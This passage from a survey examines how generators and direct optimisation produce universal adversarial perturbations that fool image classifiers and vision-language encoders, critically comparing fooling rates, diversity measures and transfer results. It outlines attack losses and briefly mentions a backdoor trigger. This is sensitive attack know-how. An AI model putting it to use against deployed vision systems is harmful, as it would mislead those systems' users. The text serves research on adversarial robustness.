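
Other recent work produces a truly universal perturbation without training a generator to produce a family of them. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, compute a single pattern without any photographs by repeatedly extracting image-like content from the pattern itself. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) also optimises a single pattern, but keeps changing the model's parameters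 and the training data as it does so, so that the pattern does not depend on one fixed version of the network.

Some attacks use diffusion models, which create an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) disturbs a diffusion model during part of its sampling process so that it produces an adversarial image in 3 to 20 steps. Each run produces a separate adversarial image, not a pattern that an attacker could add to other images.

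Other universal perturbations target diffusion models but are not generated by them. *UIBDiffusion* (2024) uses one as the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into the model before publishing it. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computes a single pattern that people can add to their photographs to disrupt editing by diffusion models. Its algorithm starts from random values within the budget, sums the gradients over several noise levels, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result.

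A diffusion model could in principle learn the family of universal perturbations, but it would need examples to train on. The same need led Mopuri and colleagues to give up the discriminator. Someone would first have to compute a large and varied collection of universal perturbations by another method, and the model would then imitate whatever part of the family that method found.

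## Experiments on whether generators capture a varied family

To capture the family of universal perturbations, a generator must produce patterns that fool the target model and represent the family as a whole. The generator papers of 2017 measure fooling directly but test variety indirectly, such as by how similar two outputs look or how many different labels the fooled model gives.

### Success on the target model

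Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate NAG generator for each of seven ImageNet networks, using 10,000 photographs, ten per class. They drew 100 perturbations from each generator and measured their fooling rates on 50,000 validation images. The table compares the mean and standard deviation of these rates with the fooling rates of the iterative algorithm and of the generator by Poursaeed and colleagues. All rates are percentages, measured with an ℓ∞ limit of 10.

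| Target model | Iterative algorithm | NAG, 100 outputs | Poursaeed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 94.10 ± 1.84 | – |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 96.44 ± 1.56 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 90.37 ± 1.55 | – |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 77.57 ± 2.77 | 83.7 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 83.78 ± 2.45 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.64 ± 2.73 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 87.24 ± 2.72 | – |

NAG beats the iterative algorithm on five of the six networks that both attacked. But the iterative algorithm's fooling rates partly depend on the stopping target its authors chose, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that generators are stronger.

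The standard deviations matter more than the averages for judging whether a generator has captured a family. If one of the 100 outputs for VGG-19 had fooled only half the images, the standard deviation would be at least 3.4 points. The reported value is 2.45, so all 100 outputs must have fooled more than half, which is the usual condition for a universal perturbation. The same calculation gives the same result for the other networks, except VGG-16, where one output could have failed. A random latent vector therefore almost always gives a working perturbation.

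Under the ℓ2 limit of 2,000, Poursaeed and colleagues report 94.9% on VGG-19, compared with 84.5% for the iterative algorithm, but only 79.5% on ResNet-152, compared with 88.5%. Under the ℓ∞ limit, they report 79.2% on Inception-v3 and compare it with 78.9% for the iterative algorithm. The 78.9% is for GoogLeNet, an earlier Inception network, so the comparison is little evidence of how the two methods differ.

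Hayes and Danezis measure error rates and write that they "consistently outperform" the iterative algorithm. Their validation results support this only for the ℓ∞ limit, where their generator causes more errors on all six networks, by 7 to 9 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.2 to 3.3 points on the three ImageNet networks. Under the ℓ2 limit, the iterative algorithm causes more errors on four of the six. They report a single error rate for each setting and no spread across outputs, so their results don't rule out that some latent vectors give weak perturbations.

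### Mixed measures and a failed replication

Hayes and Danezis' appendix mixes error rates with fooling rates, which probably favours their own generator. On VGG-19, NAG left about 16% of labels unchanged, and the network already mislabels 29% of clean images. If 29% of the unchanged labels were also wrong, NAG's error rate would be 4.7 points above its fooling rate, minus the share of images whose wrong labels the perturbation happened to correct. The true difference may well be smaller, because a perturbation can more easily change a label that the model was unsure of, but one point would be enough to put NAG ahead.

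In a second column of the appendix, for Inception-v1 (another name for GoogLeNet), Hayes and Danezis list 0.809 for their own generator, 0.792 for that of Poursaeed and colleagues, and 0.904 for NAG. The 0.792 matches the fooling rate that Poursaeed and colleagues published for Inception-v3, so this column seems to mix networks as well as measures. Still, NAG's lead on GoogLeNet is too large for the choice of measure to explain easily.

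Hayes and Danezis report in an appendix that they copied the NAG numbers from the preprint because they could not obtain the code and failed to replicate the results. They do not say how far they fell short, or whether their perturbations were too weak or too similar. The NAG paper now links to public code, and their attempt may have failed because they lacked enough detail. The failure is therefore weak evidence against NAG, but the evidence for NAG's variety still comes from one research group.

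### Fixed and changing latent vectors

Producing many perturbations might make each of them weaker. To test this, Hayes and Danezis trained generators for three CIFAR-10 networks, once with a single fixed latent vector and once with changing ones:

| Target model | Error rate, fixed vector | Error rate, changing vectors |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| DenseNet | 76.0% | 75.0% |

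They conclude that nothing is lost by producing multiple perturbations. But a collapsed generator would also pass this test, because it would in effect be solving the fixed-vector task, so the result is interesting only if the outputs differ.

Hayes and Danezis checked this with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. While training against VGG-19 on ImageNet, they repeatedly drew two latent vectors and compared the resulting perturbations. The SSIM between the two was low at first and never rose above 0.8, while the mean squared difference between their pixel values kept growing.

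An SSIM below 0.8 rules out complete collapse, but the outputs could still share most of their structure, and Hayes and Danezis call the similarity high. The growing pixel difference is less informative than it looks, because their training procedure gradually raises the scale factor that controls perturbation size. If they measured the scaled patterns, a tenfold increase in that factor would multiply the mean squared difference by 100 even if neither pattern changed shape.

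The SSIM also lacks a baseline. The inner products between perturbations from repeated runs of the iterative algorithm stayed below 0.1, but neither Hayes and Danezis nor Mopuri and colleagues report inner products for their generators' outputs. Readers therefore can't tell whether a generator gives more variety than running the iterative algorithm several times.

### Counting the labels of fooled images

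Mopuri and colleagues measured variety by its effect on the target model. They added ten NAG perturbations to the 50,000 validation images, recorded VGG-F's predictions, and averaged the ten histograms of predicted labels. They then counted how many of the most common labels it took to cover 95% of the predictions, which was 257 for NAG and 173 for the iterative algorithm. The most common labels for NAG were "jigsaw puzzle", "maypole", "otter", "dome" and "electric fan".

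The difference of 84 labels is hard to interpret because an average over ten histograms mixes variety between perturbations with variety within each one. If each of ten perturbations spread the images evenly over 25 labels that the others did not use, each would score 24 alone and the average histogram would score 238. The average histogram would also score 238 if all ten perturbations spread the images evenly over the same 250 labels, and the ten patterns could then be near copies of one another. The second case is realistic, since most single patterns of Co and colleagues' Gabor noise scatter images over many wrong labels.

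Mopuri and colleagues do not say how many perturbations they averaged for the iterative algorithm. If the 173 comes from a single perturbation, the comparison is unfair, because averaging ten runs of the iterative algorithm could raise its count too. Reporting the count for each perturbation as well as for the average would have settled both questions.

Even with a fair baseline, the count would be weak evidence of variety beyond what NAG's diversity term rewards, because it measures nearly the same thing. A high count shows that the generator met that training objective, but not that the perturbations differ in their pixels, in their effects on the hidden layers, or in which images they fool.

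In the paper's one illustration of how individual perturbations differ in effect, Mopuri and colleagues separately added four outputs of a single generator to the same photograph, and GoogLeNet gave a different wrong label each time. This generator had been trained against all seven networks at once. The researchers report similar variety for their other generators, but they don't report how often two perturbations give the same image different labels, which would be the natural way to summarize this kind of variety.

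### The cost of more weight on diversity

Mopuri and colleagues also trained three generators against ResNet-50 with different weights $\lambda$ on the diversity term:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Fooling rate | Images not fooled | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 10.96% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 13.36% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 23.74% | 348 |

They use $\lambda$ to choose between strong perturbations with limited variety and weaker ones with more. The first tenfold increase adds 62 labels and lowers the fooling rate by 2.4 points, while the second adds 33 labels and lowers it by 10.4 points. Given these numbers, their usual choice of $\lambda=1$ looks sensible.

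However, some of the added labels are probably an artefact of images that the perturbations fail to fool. These images keep their original labels, and the validation set has equal numbers of images from 1,000 classes. A perfect classifier given unperturbed images would therefore score 950, far more than any generator. The share of images that keep their labels more than doubles between the first and last rows of the table, which by itself tends to raise the count. Counting only the labels of fooled images would remove this effect. The objection does not apply to the comparison on VGG-F, where NAG and the iterative algorithm have nearly equal fooling rates.

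The experiment also lacks a run with $\lambda=0$, so it can't show how much of the variety comes from the diversity term and how much a generator would produce without it. Hayes and Danezis' generator has no such term, but they measured its outputs with SSIM instead of label counts, so their results can't serve as the missing baseline.

*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018), a follow-up by the NAG group, reports 22.5% higher diversity on VGG-F for a generator trained without photographs, and attributes the increase to the diversity term. If the baseline is again 173 labels, the generator reaches about 212, fewer than NAG's 257. The paper therefore repeats the earlier finding with a smaller effect, and its diversity measure is again close to the training objective.

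### Moving between two latent vectors

In another experiment, Mopuri and colleagues drew two random latent vectors, took ten points along the straight line between them, and turned each point into a perturbation. For ResNet-152, the patterns changed gradually and their fooling rates all lay between 87.2% and 88.2%. For GoogLeNet, circular shapes faded as curtain-like folds appeared, and the folds later gave way to waves. Mopuri and colleagues take the high fooling rates along the line as a sign that the generator has modelled the distribution faithfully.

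The gradual change is expected because the generator is a continuous function. The high fooling rates are almost as predictable. Each of the ten latent numbers varies between −1 and 1 during training, so every point on a line between two such vectors lies in the region the generator was trained on. Testing ten points on the line is therefore much like testing ten more random outputs, and the average fooling rate over 100 random outputs was already high.

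A collapsed generator would pass this test perfectly, because it would produce the same pattern and fooling rate along the whole path. The visible change from circles to curtains to waves is the useful evidence, since it shows that a single generator can produce several effective textures. The experiment also supports the view that these outputs form a connected set, but it can't show whether the generator captures the entire family or only a small connected piece, because such a path would look the same in either case.

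The line for ResNet-152 may also be unusually uniform. Its ten fooling rates span less than one point, whereas the standard deviation over 100 random outputs for the same network was 2.72 points. Testing many pairs of latent vectors, and reporting the lowest fooling rate found on the line between each pair, would give better evidence than testing one pair.

A more informative test would interpolate in pixel space, measuring the fooling rate of $t\delta_1+(1-t)\delta_2$ for two outputs $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. All these mixtures meet the ℓ∞ limit, but the generator has not trained on them. High fooling rates would therefore be evidence about the shape of the family itself, beyond what the generator learned to produce.

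### Whether varied perturbations carry different information

A training experiment in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) provides a check that does not depend on label counts. The researchers added universal perturbations to images and gave each image a new label, chosen to be uncorrelated with the original. A model trained on these images cannot predict the new labels from the original classes, so how well it generalises depends on how much useful information the perturbations contain.

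Generating a separate universal perturbation for every image would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers used one per batch. They worried that this would reduce the variety of features in the training data. But when they increased the number of distinct perturbations, generalisation improved only marginally. Making the perturbations more visually varied by other methods also had little effect.

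This suggests that perturbations can look different and still carry mostly the same information, so visual variety may be an unreliable measure. It may also mean that the extra perturbations differed in ways that do not help with this task. The experiment was a control for another question, not a study of variety, and its perturbations fooled the models on only a fraction of the training images.

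### The number of training images

The amount of training data affects the strength of NAG's perturbations considerably. Mopuri and colleagues trained generators against ResNet-152 with equal numbers of images per class:

| Training images | Fooling rate on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.54% |
| 2,000 | 73.19% |
| 4,000 | 78.18% |
| 10,000 | 87.24% |
| 50,000 | 91.16% |

One image per class is enough to make a universal perturbation in the strict sense, but the fooling rate rises by four points when the number of images increases from 10,000 to 50,000. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this improvement to better modelling of the distribution. They measured only fooling rates, so it is unclear whether using fewer images makes the perturbations more alike or makes them all weaker without changing their variety.

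Hayes and Danezis varied the size of the training set for their generator, using ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10. With 50 images, five per class, the generator reached 17.1% on the validation images. They describe this as fooling nearly a fifth of the images, but if the figure is an error rate, like their other results, more than 6 percentage points of it are mistakes the network makes on clean images. The figure was 80.2% with 10,000 images, or 20% of the training set, and 85.1% with the full set.

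Their summary nonetheless reports "no significant difference" between generators trained on many images and on few, which the jump from 17.1% to 80.2% contradicts. Directly after giving the result for 20% of the training set, they also write that performance hardly changes between 80% and 100%, so one of those percentages may be a mistake. The data support the narrower claim that most of the benefit comes from the first 10,000 images. In a separate test, varying the batch size from 16 to 128 made no significant difference.

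Weng and colleagues got a different result when they compared attack methods. When they reduced the training set for attacks on ResNet-50 to as few as 100 images, fooling rates stayed high for both directly optimised patterns and generators. They conclude that universal perturbations depend mainly on the model and very little on the data. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that photographs from other collections work almost as well as ImageNet pictures.

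The conflict with NAG could come from the different loss that Weng and colleagues used. It could also arise because their directly optimised attack has to produce only one pattern, while a generator with a diversity term has to produce many that work on the same images, which may require more data. Testing the second explanation would require training the same generator with and without the diversity term at each data size.

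The source of the images can matter too. Weng and colleagues report that replacing ImageNet with MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, makes no significant difference. For most of their losses, the change moved the average fooling rate of directly optimised patterns by less than three percentage points. But for a loss based on the gap between class scores, like the one Hayes and Danezis use, the average fell from 88.3% to 77.5%.

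### Generators compared with direct optimisation

Weng and colleagues found that generators are no stronger than direct optimisation, but the generators in their main experiments take an image as input and produce a separate perturbation for each one. They call this approach universal because one trained generator serves all images, although the perturbations do not meet the usual definition. The comparison therefore does not test generators that turn random vectors into fixed patterns.

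The results are still informative about direct optimisation, which does produce one pattern for all images. Weng and colleagues trained both kinds of attack on 20,000 ImageNet images, with six losses and the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10. The table gives fooling rates averaged over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

| What the loss encourages | One directly optimised pattern | Generator that receives the image |
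|---|---|---|
| Large responses in hidden layers | 89.97% | 92.18% |
| Scores unlike those of the clean image | 96.11% | 95.59% |
| A rival label with a higher score | 88.25% | 97.91% |
| Low probability for the original label | 94.21% | 98.95% |
| The model's least likely label | 87.93% | 87.77% |
| Low probability for the original label, relative to the clean scores | 94.20% | 98.49% |

The generators lead by 3.4 points on average, although their task is easier because they fit a perturbation to each image. With the best loss for direct optimisation, a single pattern does slightly better than the corresponding generator. The choice of loss matters at least as much as the choice between a generator and direct optimisation.

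These directly optimised patterns also give the best available evidence that NAG misses part of the family. The pattern trained to make VGG-16's scores unlike those of the clean image fooled the network on 97.31% of images. NAG's outputs for VGG-16 have an average fooling rate of 77.57% with a standard deviation of 2.77, so this pattern lies seven standard deviations above the average. For a distribution of any shape, at most about one output in 50 can lie that far above the average. The gap is five standard deviations on VGG-19 and three on ResNet-50.

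Any threshold that admits NAG's outputs to the family also admits very strong perturbations, yet NAG produces these rarely or never. The two groups may have used differently trained copies of the same networks, which could explain part of the gap, but 20 points on VGG-16 is a lot to explain this way. The missing perturbations may all be similar to patterns that NAG does produce, in which case the generator would have found the right region but not the strongest perturbations in it.

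More recent comparisons do not settle whether random-input generators can match direct optimisation. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that its direct-optimisation method has the highest fooling rates on all five networks it attacks, and leads by more than two points on GoogLeNet. The researchers reran only one competing method, SGA, which also uses direct optimisation, and took the other results from the original papers. Small differences from those results could come from the training data or the copy of the network rather than the method.

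*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) compares its evolutionary search with earlier evolutionary methods. After 64 generations, one perturbation lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a transformer network. The search limits perturbation size with a penalty that tightens over time rather than a fixed ℓ∞ limit of 10, so these results can't be compared with those for NAG. The search's population of candidates might provide varied perturbations, but the paper reports results for only one.

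### Requirements for a test of coverage

A coverage test needs universal perturbations that did not come from the generator under test. Call these reference perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$. For each one, a researcher would search for the latent vector whose output comes closest to it, then compute the share of the reference set that the generator can approximate:

$$C(r)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{i:\ \min_{z}\, d\big(G(z),\delta_i\big)\leq r\Big\}.$$

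Here $d$ is a distance measure and $r$ is the largest distance that counts as a match. The search over $z$ is feasible because the generator is differentiable and NAG's $z$ has only ten dimensions.

The reference set could draw on repeated runs of the iterative algorithm, singular vectors from different layers and Gabor patterns with high enough fooling rates, which would each contribute a different kind of perturbation. Targeted attacks would be especially useful, because their perturbations have known and clearly different effects. Hayes and Danezis made patterns that caused networks to label between 51% and 73% of images "golf ball", depending on the network. Poursaeed and colleagues' patterns for ten random classes succeeded on 52.0% of images on average. Weng and colleagues used direct optimisation and averaged 78.1% over eight target classes and three networks.

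Any perturbation that sends most images to one label is itself universal. A generator that captured the full family of universal perturbations for a 1,000-class network should therefore be able to produce something close to a targeted perturbation for every class with a successful targeted attack, such as "golf ball" or "soccer ball". None of these groups checked whether an untargeted generator can do this.

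The result would depend on how the distance between perturbations is measured. In pixel space, NAG would very likely fail because its generator has only ten latent numbers. If the family filled a 100-dimensional subspace and the generator's outputs filled a flat ten-dimensional slice of it, a typical member of the family would be at an angle of about 72 degrees to the nearest output, though a curved surface of outputs could come closer. Comparing the label probabilities that two perturbations cause on the same images would be more lenient, and would test whether the generator covers the family's different effects. A third option is to compare the sets of images that the perturbations fool. This matters for defences because two perturbations that fool the same images may expose the same weakness.

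Any distance measure needs a baseline. One baseline is the distance between a reference perturbation and another chosen at random. If the generator's nearest output is no closer to the reference perturbation than that, the generator has not captured it. A second baseline could use a simple mixture of a few known perturbations, scaled to the budget, with as many free parameters as the generator has latent inputs.

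Mopuri and colleagues could have run a less demanding test with generators they had already trained. They trained a generator for VGG-F ten times with the same loss, and the fooling rates had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. They take this stability as a sign of faithful modelling, but ten generators could be equally strong and still each learn a different part of the family. The test would check whether each generator can closely reproduce the outputs of the other nine, as it should if it covers the whole family. Any failure would prove that at least some of the ten were incomplete, but success by all ten would show only that training repeatedly leads to the same region, which may still be a small part of the family.

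## Tests of transfer across models, data and tasks

If a universal perturbation made for one network also changes most of the labels that another predicts, it belongs to both networks' families of universal perturbations, and the networks probably share some weakness.

### NAG's perturbations on other networks

Mopuri and colleagues drew ten perturbations from each of their seven NAG generators and tested them on the six networks not used to train that generator. They summarise each generator by its mean fooling rate over all seven networks, which lies between 62% and 73%. That mean includes the network used in training. Leaving it out lowers the range to 58–71%:

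| Network used in training | Mean over all seven networks | Mean over the other six | Lowest and highest of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 63.7% | 58.7% | 47.7–81.3% |
| CaffeNet | 64.1% | 58.7% | 48.6–79.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 66.2% | 62.2% | 56.4–70.5% |
| VGG-16 | 65.7% | 63.7% | 54.4–73.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.6% | 70.8% | 65.4–80.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 58.3% | 47.1–66.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.4% | 60.6% | 52.2–73.3% |

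In 39 of the 42 pairings, the mean fooling rate was above one half. Across the six networks that both methods attacked, NAG outperformed the iterative algorithm by an average of about 4 points on the network used in training and 10 points on the others. The larger lead on other networks need not come from modelling a family of perturbations, since running the iterative algorithm for longer might also have produced patterns that transfer better.

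The generator trained against VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 80.6% of images, compared with 77.6% for the generator trained against VGG-16 itself. This adds slightly to the evidence from direct optimisation that the VGG-16 generator misses strong perturbations.

Perturbations from one generator can differ a lot in how well they transfer. Those made for VGG-F fooled VGG-16 at a mean rate of 52.9%, and the standard deviation was 8.5 points, compared with 1.8 points on VGG-F itself. An attacker could test many of them on a third network and keep the best. Mopuri and colleagues suggested that a learned family of perturbations could give insight into transfer, but they did not compare the patterns that transferred well with those that transferred badly.

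More training images also improved transfer. With 1,000 images, the ResNet-152 generator had a mean fooling rate of 39.5% on three other networks. This rose to 62.9% with 10,000 images and 67.5% with 50,000. The rate on ResNet-152 itself rose by about the same number of points, so the extra data seem to have made the perturbations stronger in general.

### Shared weaknesses and general fragility

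Some networks change their predictions under almost any strong texture, so transfer between two networks is not always evidence of a specific shared weakness. Co and colleagues generated random Gabor patterns without using a network, and these had a median fooling rate of 55.5% on VGG-19. NAG perturbations made for networks other than VGG-16 and VGG-19 did hardly better, with mean fooling rates of 53–59% on VGG-19. The Gabor patterns had a slightly larger budget, 12 instead of 10, but much of this transfer could still come from a general sensitivity to texture. On ResNet-50, the transferred NAG perturbations reached 51–73%, compared with a Gabor median of 46.8%, so sensitivity to texture explains less of the transfer there.

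Fooling rates also don't measure which wrong label a network gives. For example, Zhang, Benz and colleagues' "sea lion" patterns almost never made another type of network predict "sea lion". A pattern may therefore change another network's original label without producing the same new one, which suggests that networks share a sensitivity to edges and textures more than they share detailed features of particular classes.

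### Training one generator against several networks

To train a generator against $K$ networks, Mopuri and colleagues add up the losses:

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(L_f^{(k)}+\lambda L_d^{(k)}\Big),$$

where $L_f^{(k)}$ and $L_d^{(k)}$ are the fooling loss and diversity term for network $k$. A simplified calculation shows why this sum may favour shared directions. Suppose that each network's gradient with respect to the pattern has a part $s$ common to all networks and a part $u_k$ specific to that network, with all these parts at right angles. The gradient of the sum is

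$$K s+\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k .$$

The common part grows in proportion to $K$, but the specific parts point in different directions, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. If $s$ is half as long as each $u_k$, the cosine between the total gradient and the common direction is 0.45 for one network, 0.71 for four and 0.80 for seven.

The generator can also lower the summed loss without finding a weakness that the networks share. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, it can combine a separate attack on each network into one pattern, although each attack then gets a smaller part of the perturbation budget. Distinguishing such a pattern from one that exploits a shared weakness requires tests on networks left out of training.

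Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator against all seven networks. Ten of its perturbations had an average fooling rate of about 80%, ranging from 73.7% on VGG-16 to 86.9% on CaffeNet. The seven separate generators averaged 88% on their own networks, so using one set of perturbations for all seven lowers the average fooling rate by about 8 points. The paper also compares the 80% with 72.6% for the best single-network generator, but that generator was trained against only one of the seven networks.

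Mopuri and colleagues' real test of transfer used a second generator, trained against VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It reached 76.40% on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, where they report 60–71% for the four corresponding single-network generators. The 71.26% for the VGG-16 generator does not match their main transfer results, which average 64.4% for the same pairings. A new draw of ten perturbations would rarely cause a gap that large. Training against four networks gained about 5 points over the best single-network generator if 71.26% is right, or about 12 if 64.4% is.

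However, the left-out networks are similar to the training networks. VGG-19 is a deeper version of VGG-16, ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and CaffeNet resembles VGG-F. In the main transfer results, the generators for their closest relatives fooled these three networks on 73.3%, 66.4% and 81.3% of images, an average of 73.6%. Joint training was less than 3 points better. In practice, it helps the attacker by removing the need to know which relative to choose, but the test provides little evidence about transfer to an unfamiliar design.

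Hayes and Danezis ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, using a weighted sum of the losses for three networks. Their results are error rates under an ℓ∞ limit:

| Network used in training | VGG-19 | DenseNet | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% |
| DenseNet | 54.3% | 75.0% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4% | 68.1% | 85.1% |
| All three | 49.9% | 74.2% | 84.9% |

Perturbations from the VGG-19 generator produce an error rate on ResNet-101 about 24 points below the 85.1% reached by a generator trained against ResNet-101. The paper cites a smaller drop of 5.4 points as evidence of good transfer, but that figure compares the perturbations' error rates on VGG-19 and ResNet-101, and ResNet-101 is easier to fool.

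Hayes and Danezis conclude that the jointly trained generator fools the three networks at rates comparable to those of single-network generators. On DenseNet and ResNet-101, it comes within a point of the dedicated generators. On VGG-19, it is 17 points worse than the dedicated generator and also worse than the two generators trained without VGG-19. Its average over the three networks is 69.7%, barely more than the ResNet-101 generator's 68.2%. The sum of the losses can be low even when the generator does poorly on one network, which seems to have happened here with VGG-19. The experiment did not include a fourth, unseen network.

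Both groups varied the latent vectors while training their joint generators, aiming to produce a family of patterns. Joint training might narrow that family, since a perturbation that works on every network has to meet more conditions. Mopuri and colleagues show visually varied patterns from their seven-network generator but report label counts only for single-network generators.

### Overlap between curved subspaces

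Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks' decision boundaries curve along some of the same directions. They computed the subspace of high average curvature for each of two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network, and measured the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace. An angle of zero means that the subspaces share a direction.

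The first few angles were very small, so the two networks nearly share several highly curved directions. Chance would not produce this overlap, because the smallest angle between two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images is typically nearly 70 degrees (a cosine of about 0.35).

For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took one direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace and plotted slices of VGG-16's decision boundary along it. The boundary bent towards the image in most slices. The evidence for shared curvature therefore consists of measurements on one pair of small networks and a few plots for a larger pair.

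The paper says this overlap "explains the transferability" of universal perturbations. It does not report a direct test, which would draw random perturbations from LeNet's subspace and count how many images they fool on Network-in-Network. The cause of the overlap is also unclear. It may come from the training data, since LeNet and Network-in-Network were both trained on CIFAR-10, and Vardi and colleagues' proof for two-layer networks derives a universal direction from the training data alone. Comparing networks trained on different images would help separate the effect of the data from that of the network design.

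### Perturbations aimed at early layers

Networks of different designs all need to detect simple structures such as edges, so an attack on their early layers might transfer well. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, built this idea into a generator based on that of Poursaeed and colleagues. Its loss for untargeted attacks has two parts:

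$$J=-\alpha\,J_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta)-(1-\alpha)\log\|A_1(x+\delta)\|_2 .$$

$J_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy for the correct label, and $A_1$ is the average of the first layer's feature maps, the grids of numbers the layer outputs. Lowering $J$ makes the correct label less likely and the first layer's response stronger. Hashemi and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.7$ after comparing several values on a separate set of training images.

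They justify the choice of layer by using the structural similarity index to compare average feature maps between networks. VGG-16's first-layer maps scored 0.94 against VGG-19's and 0.57 against ResNet-152's. By the sixth layer, these scores had dropped to 0.60 and 0.01. The early similarity is weak evidence of a shared vulnerability, because the average first-layer map of almost any network still resembles the input picture.

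The transfer results are strong in one direction only. A perturbation made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86.2% of images and VGG-19 on 82.4%, compared with about 70% for Poursaeed and colleagues' generator. A perturbation made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 36.3%, far below the 63.4% published for the iterative algorithm. With NAG the asymmetry is reversed. Perturbations made for VGG-19 fooled ResNet-152 on 65.4% of images, while those made for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 on 53.2%. The best direction for transfer therefore depends on the method as well as the pair of networks, and a symmetric measure such as the angle between two subspaces cannot fully predict it.

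Hashemi and colleagues' experiments also don't isolate the effect of the first-layer term on transfer, because when they varied $\alpha$, they tested each perturbation only on the network used to make it. In these tests, removing the term lowered the average fooling rate from 91.3% to 84.7%, and most of that drop came from VGG-19. The generator takes a random image-sized input, but its loss has no diversity term. The paper evaluates one perturbation per source network, so its evidence on transfer is about single patterns rather than a family of them.

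Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP*, target early layers without using any photographs. They start from random noise and optimise a single pattern $v$ directly. Let $C^{(i)}_+$ contain the positive outputs of convolution layer $i$ and $C^{(i)}_-$ the negative ones. The method maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{l'}\log\|C^{(i)}_+(v)\|_2-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{l''}\log\|C^{(i)}_-(v)\|_2 .$$

ReLU units pass on only positive values. Raising the first sum therefore strengthens the signals that reach the next layer, and lowering the second lets more signals through by pushing some slightly negative outputs above zero. The limits $l'$ and $l''$ exclude later layers, which for ResNet-152 means the last 70% in the first sum and the last 80% in the second. The optimiser also adds the pattern to artificial images of noise or jigsaw-like patches, moving from simple to more complex ones.

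Under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10, the method's average fooling rate was 86.4% when the pattern was tested on the network used to make it. The rate was 94.3% on VGG-16 and 67.5% on ResNet-152. Photographs seem to help much more on ResNet-152, where NAG, which uses them, reached 87.2%.

Across the twenty pairings of different networks, TRM-UAP's transfer rates ranged from 27% to 90%, with an average of 60%. The highest rates were between VGG-16 and VGG-19. The paper labels the rows of its transfer table as the attacked networks, but the rows and columns are probably swapped. If the labels were right, a pattern made on VGG-16 would fool ResNet-152 on 77.2% of images, about ten points more than a pattern made on ResNet-152 itself. The swapped reading is more plausible because VGG-16 is easier to fool in most other experiments. The average is the same either way and is close to the averages of NAG's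 weaker generators, although the two studies tested different sets of networks. A pattern can therefore transfer fairly well without depending on any particular photographs, but TRM-UAP does not learn a family of patterns.

### Vision-language models and vision transformers

The networks in these tests are all convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. Vision-language models often use them as the image encoder, and a perturbation succeeds against these models if it breaks the match between an image and its caption.

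Fang and colleagues adapted the iterative algorithm and Poursaeed and colleagues' generator to attack vision-language models on a caption-search task. They found the success rates unsatisfactory, especially on models not used to make the perturbation, and attribute this to the methods' exclusive focus on the image. They tested their own single pair of image and text perturbations on six models and several tasks, including describing a picture and locating an object named in a sentence, and report high transfer between models.

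*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) also seeks one pattern for many models and tasks, and perturbs only the image. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) tests transfer between data sets more directly. It computes one whole-image perturbation from 1,000 captioned pictures in MS COCO and another from 1,000 in Flickr30k, then applies each to the test images of both data sets. It reports good transfer across data sets and models, but it has only one whole-image perturbation per data set, so it provides no evidence about a family of perturbations.

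*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest multi-model attack. It targets CLIP models, which have one encoder for images and another for text. The attack optimises a single pattern to make each image encoder's output for the perturbed picture as different as possible from its output for the clean picture. It draws on collections of 16, 32 or 64 encoders. The smallest collection is half vision transformers and half convolutional encoders.

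Computing gradients for 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so each step uses only a quarter of the collection. The program picks the encoders with the highest scores

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

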